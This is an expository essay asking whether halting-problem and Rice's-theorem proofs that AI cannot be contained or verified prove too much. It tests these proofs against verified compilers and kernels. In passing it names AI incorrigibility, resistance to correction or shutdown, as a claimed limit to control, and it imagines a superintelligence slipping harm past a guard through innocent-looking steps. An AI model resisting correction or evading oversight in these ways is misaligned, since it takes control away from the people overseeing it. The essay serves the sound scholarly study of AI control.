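# Do computability proofs that AI cannot be verified prove too much?

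## Undecidability and the charge of proving too much

Computability theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used one of its oldest results to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about the alignment of an arbitrary AI model, though they exempt AIs built from parts proven to be aligned. Critics reply that the reasoning applies to much more than AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that a similar argument "could show that all programs are unpredictable", even though a program that prints one harmless sentence and then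 finishes is plainly predictable. The essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* reports the same objection with a calculator as its example: no algorithm can tell, for every possible system, whether it will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. Unless something separates the AI from the calculator, the proofs establish less about AI than Alfonseca, Melo and their colleagues conclude.

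### Programs that take programs as input

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is the data it works on. Since a program is itself text, it can be the input to another program. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this precise. He described an abstract machine that moves along a tape of squares and reads one symbol at a time. Its next move depends only on that symbol and on which of finitely many internal states the machine is in. Turing showed how to encode the table of a machine's moves as a single whole number, so that another machine can take this description as input. He then designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. An ordinary computer is a universal machine in this sense, if one ignores the limit on its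 memory.

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. If the program stops, running it settles the matter, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop later or never. The hard cases are programs that run for ever without repeating. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, observe that a program caught in a repeating loop is easier to deal with, because the repetition can eventually be detected. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, illustrates how powerful an algorithm for the halting problem would be. We could settle Fermat's last theorem without any number theory by writing a program that searches for a counterexample and using the algorithm to determine whether the search ever stops.

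No such algorithm exists. The usual proof starts by supposing that some algorithm D always reports correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use D to write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input and runs D to find out whether p would halt if given its own text. If D reports that p would halt, q loops forever; if D reports that p would not, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if D reports that it doesn't, and loops forever if D reports that it does. D is wrong about q in both cases, so no algorithm can be correct for every program and input.

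Mathematicians call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that it is a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases and no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases may still be easy.

Textbooks commonly credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that his 1936 paper does not contain it. The word "halt" does not occur there, and Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. This is nearly the same as the halting problem, because we can make a program print a special symbol just before it stops, so that it stops exactly when it prints that symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958,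 so Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the result.

Turing also knew a more direct proof of his main theorem but chose not to give it. He thought it "perfectly sound", but feared it might leave the reader with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". Readers of the AI papers may well have the same feeling without objecting to the mathematics, which CSER fully accept.

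### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. It states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over the set of all programs.

A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. "Ever outputs 3" is semantic because if two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, since a short program and a long one can compute the same thing, and it can be decided by counting. Stopping within a thousand steps on a particular input is not semantic either, even though it seems to be a fact about the program's behaviour, because two programs with identical outputs can differ in it. Rice's theorem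 therefore does not apply to it, and running the program for a thousand steps is enough to decide it.

The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property at hand. Suppose some algorithm could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs 3. For any program a and any input i, we can write a new program t that first runs a on i, with a's output suppressed, and then outputs 3. If a halts on i, t outputs 3. If a runs forever, t never outputs anything. The algorithm's answer for t would therefore reveal whether a halts on i, using only the text of t and without anyone having to run it. Since a and i could be anything, the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

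The argument doesn't depend on the number 3. It would work equally well with computing squares, running the monthly payroll, or (as Alfonseca and colleagues have it) an act that harms people. If even a program with no output has a property, such as "never outputs 3", the same proof shows that the opposite property is undecidable. The original property is then undecidable too, because an algorithm for either one would decide the other by swapping yes and no. Safety is usually such a property, because a program that does nothing normally counts as safe.

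Both sides of the AI dispute have stated Rice's theorem too broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, where non-trivial means only that some programs have it and some don't, and CSER write of "any particular property". Taken literally, this is false, as the hundred-line example shows. The slip matters for safety because whether the theorem applies depends on the specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A rule that forbids certain outputs is semantic, whereas one that forbids certain instructions in the code is not, and a program can enforce it by reading the text. Compilers for many programming languages do something like this when they reject code that breaks the language's typing rules, which excludes a class of errors that no algorithm could detect in arbitrary programs.

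### The errors a checker may make

In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already specified precisely what must not happen. We can then call a program safe if it meets that specification. A general safety checker would be a single algorithm that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program is safe. Rice's theorem rules out such a checker when the specification is semantic and some programs meet it while others do not.

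Undecidability does not rule out checkers that make mistakes. There are two kinds of mistake, and one is much more serious than the other. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe program, but it may refuse safe ones. A complete checker certifies every safe program, but it may also certify unsafe ones. The table covers only checkers that always finish and either certify or refuse the program.

| Checker | May refuse a safe program | May certify an unsafe program |
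|---|---|---|
| Sound but not complete | Yes | No |
| Complete but not sound | No | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Both, for every program (a general safety checker) | No | No |

It is trivial to make a checker sound by having it refuse every program, or complete by having it certify every program. The interesting question about a sound checker is therefore how many useful programs it certifies. Rice's theorem does little to answer this. It implies that a sound checker will always fail to certify some safe programs, but not which ones, or whether anybody would want them.

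Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice one must live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not say whether the error is refusing harmless machines, which would mean losing their usefulness, or approving harmful ones, which would allow the harm that the checker was there to prevent.

A checker that doesn't always have to finish can solve half of the "ever outputs 3" problem. It can run the program on all possible inputs in rotation, a few steps of each at a time, and if the program outputs 3 on any of them, the checker will eventually find out. But if the program never outputs 3, the search never ends. When 3 stands for harm, the checker can eventually expose any unsafe program but can never clear a safe one, and anyone deciding whether to switch a system on needs to know that it is safe. In the Max Planck Society's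 announcement of the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, raised a related worry that an observer might be unable to tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain it, which would make the algorithm unusable.

### What it means to prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, collects several nineteenth-century definitions, of which J. W. Gilbart's, from 1857, best fits the present dispute. Gilbart wrote that such an argument, followed to all its consequences, would "also prove other points that neither of the disputants admit to be true". It is important that both sides reject these other points.

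The classical case is Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm argued that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo, a monk at Marmoutier, replied that the same reasoning would also prove the existence of a perfect island, since an island that did not exist would not be perfect. There is no such island, so something is wrong with Anselm's argument.

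Gaunilo's island does not show what is wrong with Anselm's argument. Mizrahi distinguishes three things that the charge of proving too much might mean: the argument is valid but has a false premise, its premises are true but its form is invalid, or, more weakly, its premises give the conclusion some support but do not settle it. People who make the charge often don't say which they mean.

The blogger egdaylight recounts an example of this difficulty from the history of the halting problem. In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a proof of a few lines. He assumed a function T that gives "true" for every program that terminates and "false" for every other, derived a contradiction, and concluded that T cannot exist. H. G. ApSimon wrote in to object that T exists by definition, because every program either terminates or doesn't. He added that Strachey had tacitly assumed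 that the self-referring routine built from T was a genuine program, and that the contradiction could not show which of the two assumptions was false. In modern terms, T exists as a function, but no algorithm computes it.

The blog post *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) recommends the tactic for cutting through disputes that might otherwise never end. The tactic is appealing because the critic does not have to find the mistake in the argument, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. AI could be unverifiable even if a particular argument for that is bad. CSER is careful on this point, adding that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which it counts as a great potential source of risk.

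Stripped to its bones, the argument about AI goes like this:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.
2. An advanced AI is a program.
3. So nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe.

With a suitable specification, line 1 is a theorem. If we replace the AI with a calculator, and safety with behaving as a calculator should, line 1 is still a theorem and line 2 is still true, but line 3 is false. This is the parity argument, the reply that an impossibility proof about AI applies equally to things that people do verify or trust. Both premises remain true after the substitution, so the fault in this bare version must lie in the inference. Published versions of the proof usually contain more, and the question is whether the additions repair the inference. Haider, for instance, lists the halting problem among the results that "collectively prove the impossibility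 of AI containment", and a claim that strong needs a step from all programs to the particular AI being contained.

A defender of the proofs can respond by showing a relevant difference between the two cases. Anselm did this by answering that his reasoning held only for the greatest conceivable being, not for islands. Alfonseca and colleagues can do the same, because they assume that a superintelligence must be able to act as a universal machine and so run any program, which a pocket calculator cannot do. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* relies on the same difference but makes a weaker claim. It puts the burden of proof on the people who build the AI, who would have to show at least that their system will not use arbitrary programs in its work.

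Another response is to accept the unwelcome conclusion. This can succeed because, as Gilbart's "neither" implies, the charge fails once one side accepts the supposedly absurd result. A defender might say that ordinary software is unverifiable too, but that this threatens catastrophe only with superintelligence, an answer called the stakes reply below. The claim that ordinary software is unverifiable is easier to believe of an operating system than of a program that prints one sentence.

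The remaining option is to keep the theorem and give up the faulty step. The conclusion then weakens from "nobody can verify an advanced AI" to "there is no general safety checker". Melo and colleagues are already close to this position. They hold that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but also that there is an enumerable set of AIs that are proven to be aligned, built from a finite set of operations that are themselves proven to be aligned. CSER could agree with both claims.

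## The proofs that AI safety cannot be verified

Alfonseca and colleagues generously assume that somebody has already written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable way to keep a superintelligence from harming anyone. They ask whether a computer could carry it out. The superintelligence is a program R, and its input D is the state of the world. R acts on the world according to what it computes from D, which they write as R(D).

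"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" divides containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is TRUE and allows it if the result is FALSE. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in computing Harm.

### The harm proof

The proof uses a small program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T does no harm, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I.

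Suppose that some algorithm computed Harm and always finished with the right answer. To find out whether T halts on I, we could give it HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input. An output of TRUE would mean that T halts, and FALSE that it runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no algorithm computes Harm (the paper's Theorem 1).

Suppose T is the earlier search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous when it runs T, a checker would have to determine whether the theorem is true.

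CSER point out that the core of the argument is not original but goes back to Rice. It is the construction used above for programs that output 3, with causing harm in place of outputting 3. This hardly weakens the argument, because the theorem is as secure as the undecidability of the halting problem and does not depend on any particular account of harm.

The proof also does not depend on how the checker works, although Alfonseca and colleagues somewhat obscure this. They argue that a solution would have to simulate R in isolation, because the test itself must not hurt anyone, and their abstract gives the impossibility of such a simulation as the reason containment fails. The proof does not use this step. Theorem 1 would still apply to a checker that studied the text of R without running it, so replacing simulation with cleverer reasoning would not avoid the result.

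### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

HaltHarm is not intelligent, and Theorem 1 is not specifically about AI. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that they need a further step to reach superintelligence, and they supply it as Assumption 2. They assume, first, that R can simulate a universal machine and that D includes every input such a machine could run, and second, that R's programming language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans().

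They justify the first part by saying that R and D are "arbitrarily complex", in line with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. They also quote Turing's 1948 remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. If a clerk can carry out any program by hand, something far more capable presumably can too. The second part is also easy to grant, since almost anything able to act on the world can do some damage.

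The assumption matters because it seems to answer the objection that engineers verify one system at a time and don't need a checker for all programs. A universal machine is one system, but its inputs include all programs. Suppose we give R an input D that describes a program T and its input I, with instructions to run T on I and then harm people if T finishes. If R follows these instructions, no algorithm can decide for every D whether R will harm people, even though R never changes. This is the strongest form of the impossibility position, because the undecidability applies to a single machine.

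However, Assumption 2 does not quite establish that R carries out the programs it is given. It requires that R can simulate T and that R's language contains a harmful operation. A machine that could simulate any program, but whose own code never called HarmHumans(), would meet both requirements and still be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues pass over this case by treating the superintelligent machine as a "super-set of the Turing machines", as if R might do anything that some program would do.

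They use Theorem 1 and Assumption 2 to derive Corollary 3, which states that the containment problem is incomputable. They explain that this means no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem.

### What "containable" requires

Much depends on how they define containment. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy "prevents its acting on the external world" when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, "and allows it otherwise".

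Without the last four words of the definition, containment would be easy to compute, because a strategy that blocked every run would never let any harm through. Those words require the strategy to allow every harmless run, so anyone could tell whether a run was harmful by seeing whether the strategy blocked it. An algorithm for Control could then be used to compute Harm, which Theorem 1 rules out. In the terms introduced earlier, the definition requires a checker that is both sound and complete.

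Alfonseca and colleagues demand this because they worry that the most secure containment could make the AI useless. But a strategy that blocked all harmful runs and allowed nearly all the useful ones would fail their definition, just as a strategy that blocked everything would.

The definition in words is also looser than the functions in code. It requires the strategy to stop R when there is a reason to predict harm, but Control has to stop R whenever harm would follow, even if nobody could have had a reason to expect it. The proof concerns only this stricter requirement.

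Control must also decide before the run begins. Someone guarding against HaltHarm could instead let T run indefinitely and block any call to HarmHumans(). This would prevent the harm without interrupting harmless computations, and the guard wouldn't need to know in advance whether T halts. It works because the harm in the example is a single labelled instruction. A superintelligence might do harm through a long series of actions that each looked innocent, and a guard might not recognise the harm until too late. That would be a serious difficulty, but a different one from the halting problem.

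### The qualifications and the headlines

Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in their 2021 paper than in its title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. In their list of definitions, they note that the halting result "does not assert that no program can be predicted to halt", only that not every program can be. They added this note after their 2016 preprint, along with a concession, directly after the corollary, that approximate solutions with a small error rate remain possible. In the abstract, where they had called "such containment" impossible in principle, they wrote "total containment" in 2021.

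Both versions acknowledge formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues call it a fruitful area of research and mention its use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They say it succeeds because it deals with "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". They then argue that no such restriction can help with superintelligence. A superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any program), would have powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as its input. They write that this "seems unavoidable" if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

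The point about the language is weak, because even a program that prints one harmless sentence is usually written in a Turing-complete language. The point about the world is more substantial. A train scheduler deals with tracks, signals and timetables, and its designers can list the situations it may face, but nobody can do that for a machine whose task is to end poverty. Still, this is a judgement about engineering, and neither Theorem 1 nor Rice's theorem supports it. The theorems leave open whether a restricted class of programs could include one capable enough to be useful against an epidemic.

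Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They argue that no algorithm can detect the property "displays superintelligence" in every program, because some programs have it and others lack it. The same argument applies to "plays chess", yet people have little trouble recognising a chess program. The parity argument therefore counts against this inference even before the question of safety arises.

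Most of these qualifications were missing from the public coverage. The Max Planck Society announced that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The announcement gave the narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, only further down. Two headlines from the same month had no qualifications at all, The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) and ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021). Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) had the answer "No" in its headline, but it also quoted an email from Alfonseca saying, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all."

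Alfonseca had sounded more pessimistic when Motherboard covered the preprint, saying he doubted that anyone could guarantee the harmlessness of a superintelligent AI, supposing one could exist at all. One can believe this without thinking that the theorem proves it. CSER wrote its response partly because many summaries had taken the paper to show that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that were right, CSER observed, it would be a reason to move resources away from both formal verification and AI safety research.

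### Broader claims of impossibility

Other writers have gone further than Alfonseca and colleagues, often by combining computability theory with quite different arguments. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that the problem of controlling AI "is not solvable" and that the best we can hope for is safer AI, never completely safe AI. He begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is not of an unsolvable kind before they invest in solving it, he says, and to his knowledge nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. This is a fair complaint about how the field has proceeded, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible.

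Yampolskiy follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in distinguishing two uses of "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or just "I can't see any way to do that". He says he is aiming at the first, with mathematical proofs "where possible".

Yampolskiy also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that if we could control that, we could control anything simpler. But being unable to control it would not mean that we couldn't control simpler systems, as he acknowledges. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", and he leaves the easy and average cases to future work. So his conclusion, even if correct, does not cover every AI we might want to build. He thinks we will eventually have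 to face the hardest case anyway, but that is a forecast about technology.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws heavily on Yampolskiy and defines complete control more exactly, as the ability to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. These are separate abilities, since a programmer can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves without being able to predict any of them. An argument that an advanced AI will be unpredictable therefore does not by itself show that it will break a given rule.

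Haider lists five limits to control, and the support for them varies widely. The incomputability of containment restates the result of Alfonseca and colleagues. For incompleteness, Haider cites Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, and compares it to the order "Disobey this order". No agent can carry out that order, but this does not show that an agent cannot obey an order to stay out of a power station's control system. Indeterminacy is the philosophical thesis that no set of rules can fully capture morality, which would make a specification hard to write rather than hard to check. Incorrigibility, an AI's resistance to correction or shutdown, is supported by simulations and analysis of particular designs.

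Haider's appendix offers a proof of the remaining limit, unverifiability, based on Löb's theorem. Let S be the formal system in which an AI reasons, and let A be the statement that the AI is safe. By Löb's theorem, if S can prove the conditional "if A is provable in S, then A is true", S can also prove A. According to Haider, an AI must prove this conditional to verify its own safety. S would then prove A even if the AI were unsafe, so S could not reliably establish the AI's safety.

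The AI does not need to prove the conditional first. If it can prove A directly, and if S proves only true statements, then it is safe. Löb's theorem rules out a consistent system that proves the conditional for every statement, which would amount to guaranteeing all of its own proofs in advance. This does create a difficulty for Haider's example, a machine called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Deep Thought 1.0 is to design a more powerful successor whose actions it cannot foresee one by one. It would help to be able to trust all of the successor's proofs in advance, but Löb's theorem makes that difficult. Haider infers that no containment mechanism can be foolproof. That conclusion would also cover people who check a machine from outside using a stronger system than the machine's own, and the theorem does not rule out such checks. Haider's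 practical advice is more modest, which is to give up on complete control and put the resources into monitoring, human oversight and risk management.

The most sweeping recent claim appears in a peer-reviewed paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues say they prove that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable". They propose living with misalignment by maintaining a diverse population of competing AIs, so that no single one dominates.

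One of their arguments starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and appears at greater length in a 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They say that an AI capable of general intelligence must be a universal machine and will encounter statements that are true but unprovable in its formal framework. It will then have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes. They argue that any system of constraints imposed from above will also be incomplete, so no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee full predictability. They contrast this with systems confined to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication. They consider such systems predictable but too weak for general intelligence.

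Gödel's theorem does guarantee that unprovable statements exist, but the inference that the AI will behave unpredictably when it meets one is doubtful. For example, we could program a machine to search for a proof for an hour and then print "don't know" if it finds none. Its response to an unprovable statement would be entirely predictable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also don't show that "this AI is safe" is unprovable for any particular AI.

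Their formal proof is in a separate document, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, and works much as HaltHarm does. It uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine M on an input x. If M halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value. If M never halts, the outputs keep changing, for instance by oscillating. An algorithm that could decide, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

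That much is sound, but it is a result about stability, not human values. An agent might settle permanently on something dreadful, or keep varying its answers without ever doing harm. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend the result from the agent built for the proof to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent based on a large language model, although the proof leaves open that we could decide whether the outputs settle for a great many such agents. They also conclude from the same proof that steering an AI's behaviour is "equally impossible". Yet in their own example, we can make the agent's outputs settle by stopping the simulation after an hour and fixing the output, even though we may be unable to predict whether they would ever settle without intervention.

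They can hardly mean literally that steering is impossible, since they also report experiments in which agents influence one another. In debates on ethical questions, openly available models often changed their positions when models prompted to be subversive argued with them. Proprietary models seldom changed theirs, but they faced a human expert rather than subversive models. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, the senior author, Hector Zenil, says that sufficiently strong AI "cannot be fully controlled or predicted" but that agents can be influenced. The word "fully" makes this much weaker than the claim that steering is impossible.

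*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a precise meaning to "unverifiability", a term Yampolskiy had used informally. It means that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AIs infallibly, completely and in a feasible amount of time. The preprint extends this claim to finite machines and self-modifying systems, and infers that only an AI that is no longer general can be certified to stay safe. It grants that one fixed system can be verified at one moment.

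## The reply from ordinary software

The parity argument appears most clearly in the response that CSER published in February 2021, a month after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues came out. With its steps numbered, the reply goes like this:

1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe.
2. The proof of this works just as well for other kinds of behaviour, so it applies to ordinary software as much as to AI.
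3. Engineers nevertheless predict what particular pieces of software will do, and sometimes prove it.
4. So the lack of a procedure for every program does not prevent people from proving things about a particular one.
5. An AI system is a particular program, so the theorem alone does not show that nobody can verify it.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. CSER support it with their one-sentence program, a passing mention of a verified operating system, and an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, because finding it took an idea about right-angled triangles rather than a method for settling all of mathematics.

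CSER also claim that it "takes deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This claim is more optimistic than the argument requires, and perhaps too optimistic.

The Collatz program, for instance, starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats these steps until it reaches 1. It takes only a few lines to write, and nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number. Its behavior may be predictable in principle, but people can clearly write very puzzling programs easily. Premise 3 requires only that some programs worth caring about are not this puzzling.

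### Replacing harm with wrong machine code

A compiler translates programs written in a language such as C into the machine code that a processor executes. An error in a compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one without anyone noticing.

The harm proof applies to compilers if we replace the last instruction of HaltHarm. The new program, HaltMiscompile, runs T on I and then emits machine code that does not match the source program it received, so it emits wrong machine code if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it ever emits wrong machine code would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

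HaltMiscompile produces nothing when T runs forever, so one might object that it is hardly a compiler. We can fix this by having it run T on I for only as many steps as there are characters in the source program. If T halts within that limit, HaltMiscompile emits wrong code. Otherwise it translates the program correctly, using the method of some working compiler. It now always finishes. If T never halts on I, the compiler is correct for every source program, but if T halts after a million steps, the compiler is correct only for programs shorter than a million characters. Deciding whether it is correct therefore still requires deciding whether T halts on I.

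No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct. Alfonseca and colleagues would presumably agree, since they list source code verification alongside containment as an incomputable problem of practical importance. If the bare argument about AI were valid, nobody could verify any particular compiler.

### A compiler with a proof

CompCert's *Context and motivations* traces compiler verification to a 1967 proof about translating arithmetic expressions, which researchers checked by machine in 1972. CompCert, a verified compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues first released in 2008, compiles almost all of the C language and optimises the code it produces.

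Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof establishes that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and that program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Undefined behaviour means operations to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Observable behaviour includes whether the program stops and its inputs and outputs.

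The theorem's guarantee applies only "if CompCert succeeds", so a compiler that rejected every program with an error message would satisfy the theorem, just as a checker that refuses everything is sound. The proof does not show that CompCert will accept the programs people want to compile, so users have to find that out by using it.

In 2009 CompCert translated a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved that the program would exchange the same inputs and outputs after each pass as before it. Together, these results prove the same for the whole translation. He used the proof assistant Coq, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The work came to 42,000 lines, about three quarters of them proof, and took roughly three person-years.

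CompCert's correctness theorem covers infinitely many source programs, including some for which nobody knows whether they halt. CompCert can compile these without determining whether they halt, because it only has to produce machine code that halts if the source program does and runs forever if the source program does. A proof about one program can therefore cover every input, even when some inputs are programs whose behavior nobody can predict.

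One pass of Leroy's compiler has to fit a program's variables into the processor's small number of registers. The algorithm for doing this well was hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved and wrote a simple checker that he did prove correct. The checker examines each result and stops the compilation if it finds a fault. More generally, no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so a sound checker for arbitrary translations has to reject some correct ones.

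### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested how much the proof achieved. Their program Csmith generates random C programs, each with only one correct interpretation under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

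Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which is for bugs serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

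Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too. Six were in its front end, which Leroy's team had not verified, and made it silently produce wrong code. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor used in the proof. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor could not represent. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, caught the mistake. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes, which the theorem allows.

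However, they found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that does much of the optimisation. The middle end accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC and at least 75 of the 202 in LLVM. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the code that had contained bugs. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is good evidence that the proof made a difference, but it doesn't cover all of C, because Csmith did not generate programs with features such as floating-point numbers or recursion.

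About a tenth of Csmith's programs apparently never stopped, so Yang and colleagues set a time limit. They could have made Csmith generate only programs that were sure to stop, but thought this would restrict the tests too much.

The proof still leaves people with a good deal to trust. Monniaux and Boulmé report that users have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. CompCert also depends on a tool that translates Coq code into OCaml, another programming language, and on some handwritten OCaml code. A careless developer could declare in Coq that an outside function always returns at least 3, then supply one that returns 0. Coq would accept a proof that a test relying on this assumption always succeeds, but the test would fail when run. Monniaux and Boulmé found no such assumptions about how outside functions behave in CompCert. They also think it highly unlikely that its designers would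 accidentally hit a Coq bug that let a wrong optimisation past both inspection and testing.

A defender of the impossibility proofs could say that CompCert is therefore not really verified. That is true if "verified" means that nothing can go wrong, but the halting problem is not the reason. Doubts remain about whether the formal descriptions are accurate and the tools are reliable, and these would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

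Computability proofs have not stopped engineers from relying on the CompCert compiler in aircraft. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

### A kernel that runs other people's programs

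The best-known verified operating-system component is seL4. It is a kernel, the part that controls access to memory and other resources. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years.

Klein's team proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what a more abstract specification permits. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Trusting the compiler was a substantial assumption, and Yang and colleagues cite seL4 as a verification effort that a faulty C compiler could undermine. For some processors, later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine code against the C. Other proofs showed that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs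 may access which data. Its developers now maintain proofs for particular versions on Arm, RISC-V and x86 processors, but they still assume that the hardware works as described.

A kernel is a closer parallel to the superintelligence in the harm proof than a compiler is, because it runs whatever programs its users load. No algorithm can predict what all of those programs will do, but Klein's team didn't need to predict them to prove that the kernel would refuse a forbidden request from any program. Their proof doesn't cover what a program does with the permissions it has. A program allowed to send email, for instance, can send fraudulent email without breaking the kernel's rules.

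### Proving that programs stop

Despite the halting problem, people can even use automatic tools to prove that programs terminate. Undecidability doesn't rule out such tools, because they may return "unknown". The challenge is to keep that result rare enough for the tools to be useful.

Turing proposed the basic method thirteen years after his undecidability paper. Consider a loop with two whole numbers, x and y, that repeats as long as both are above zero. On each pass, the user either reduces x by 1 and increases y by 1, or just reduces y by 1. Either way, 2x + y falls by exactly 1. A positive whole number cannot keep falling forever and stay positive, so the loop must stop.

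Now suppose that whenever x falls, the user can set y to any number. No formula that always gives a natural number can fall on every pass, because the user can make y as large as they like after the loop has begun. The loop still stops, since x never rises and y can fall only a limited number of times before x has to fall. Modern termination provers handle such cases by combining several measures. Here they would show that over any stretch of passes, either x or y has fallen.

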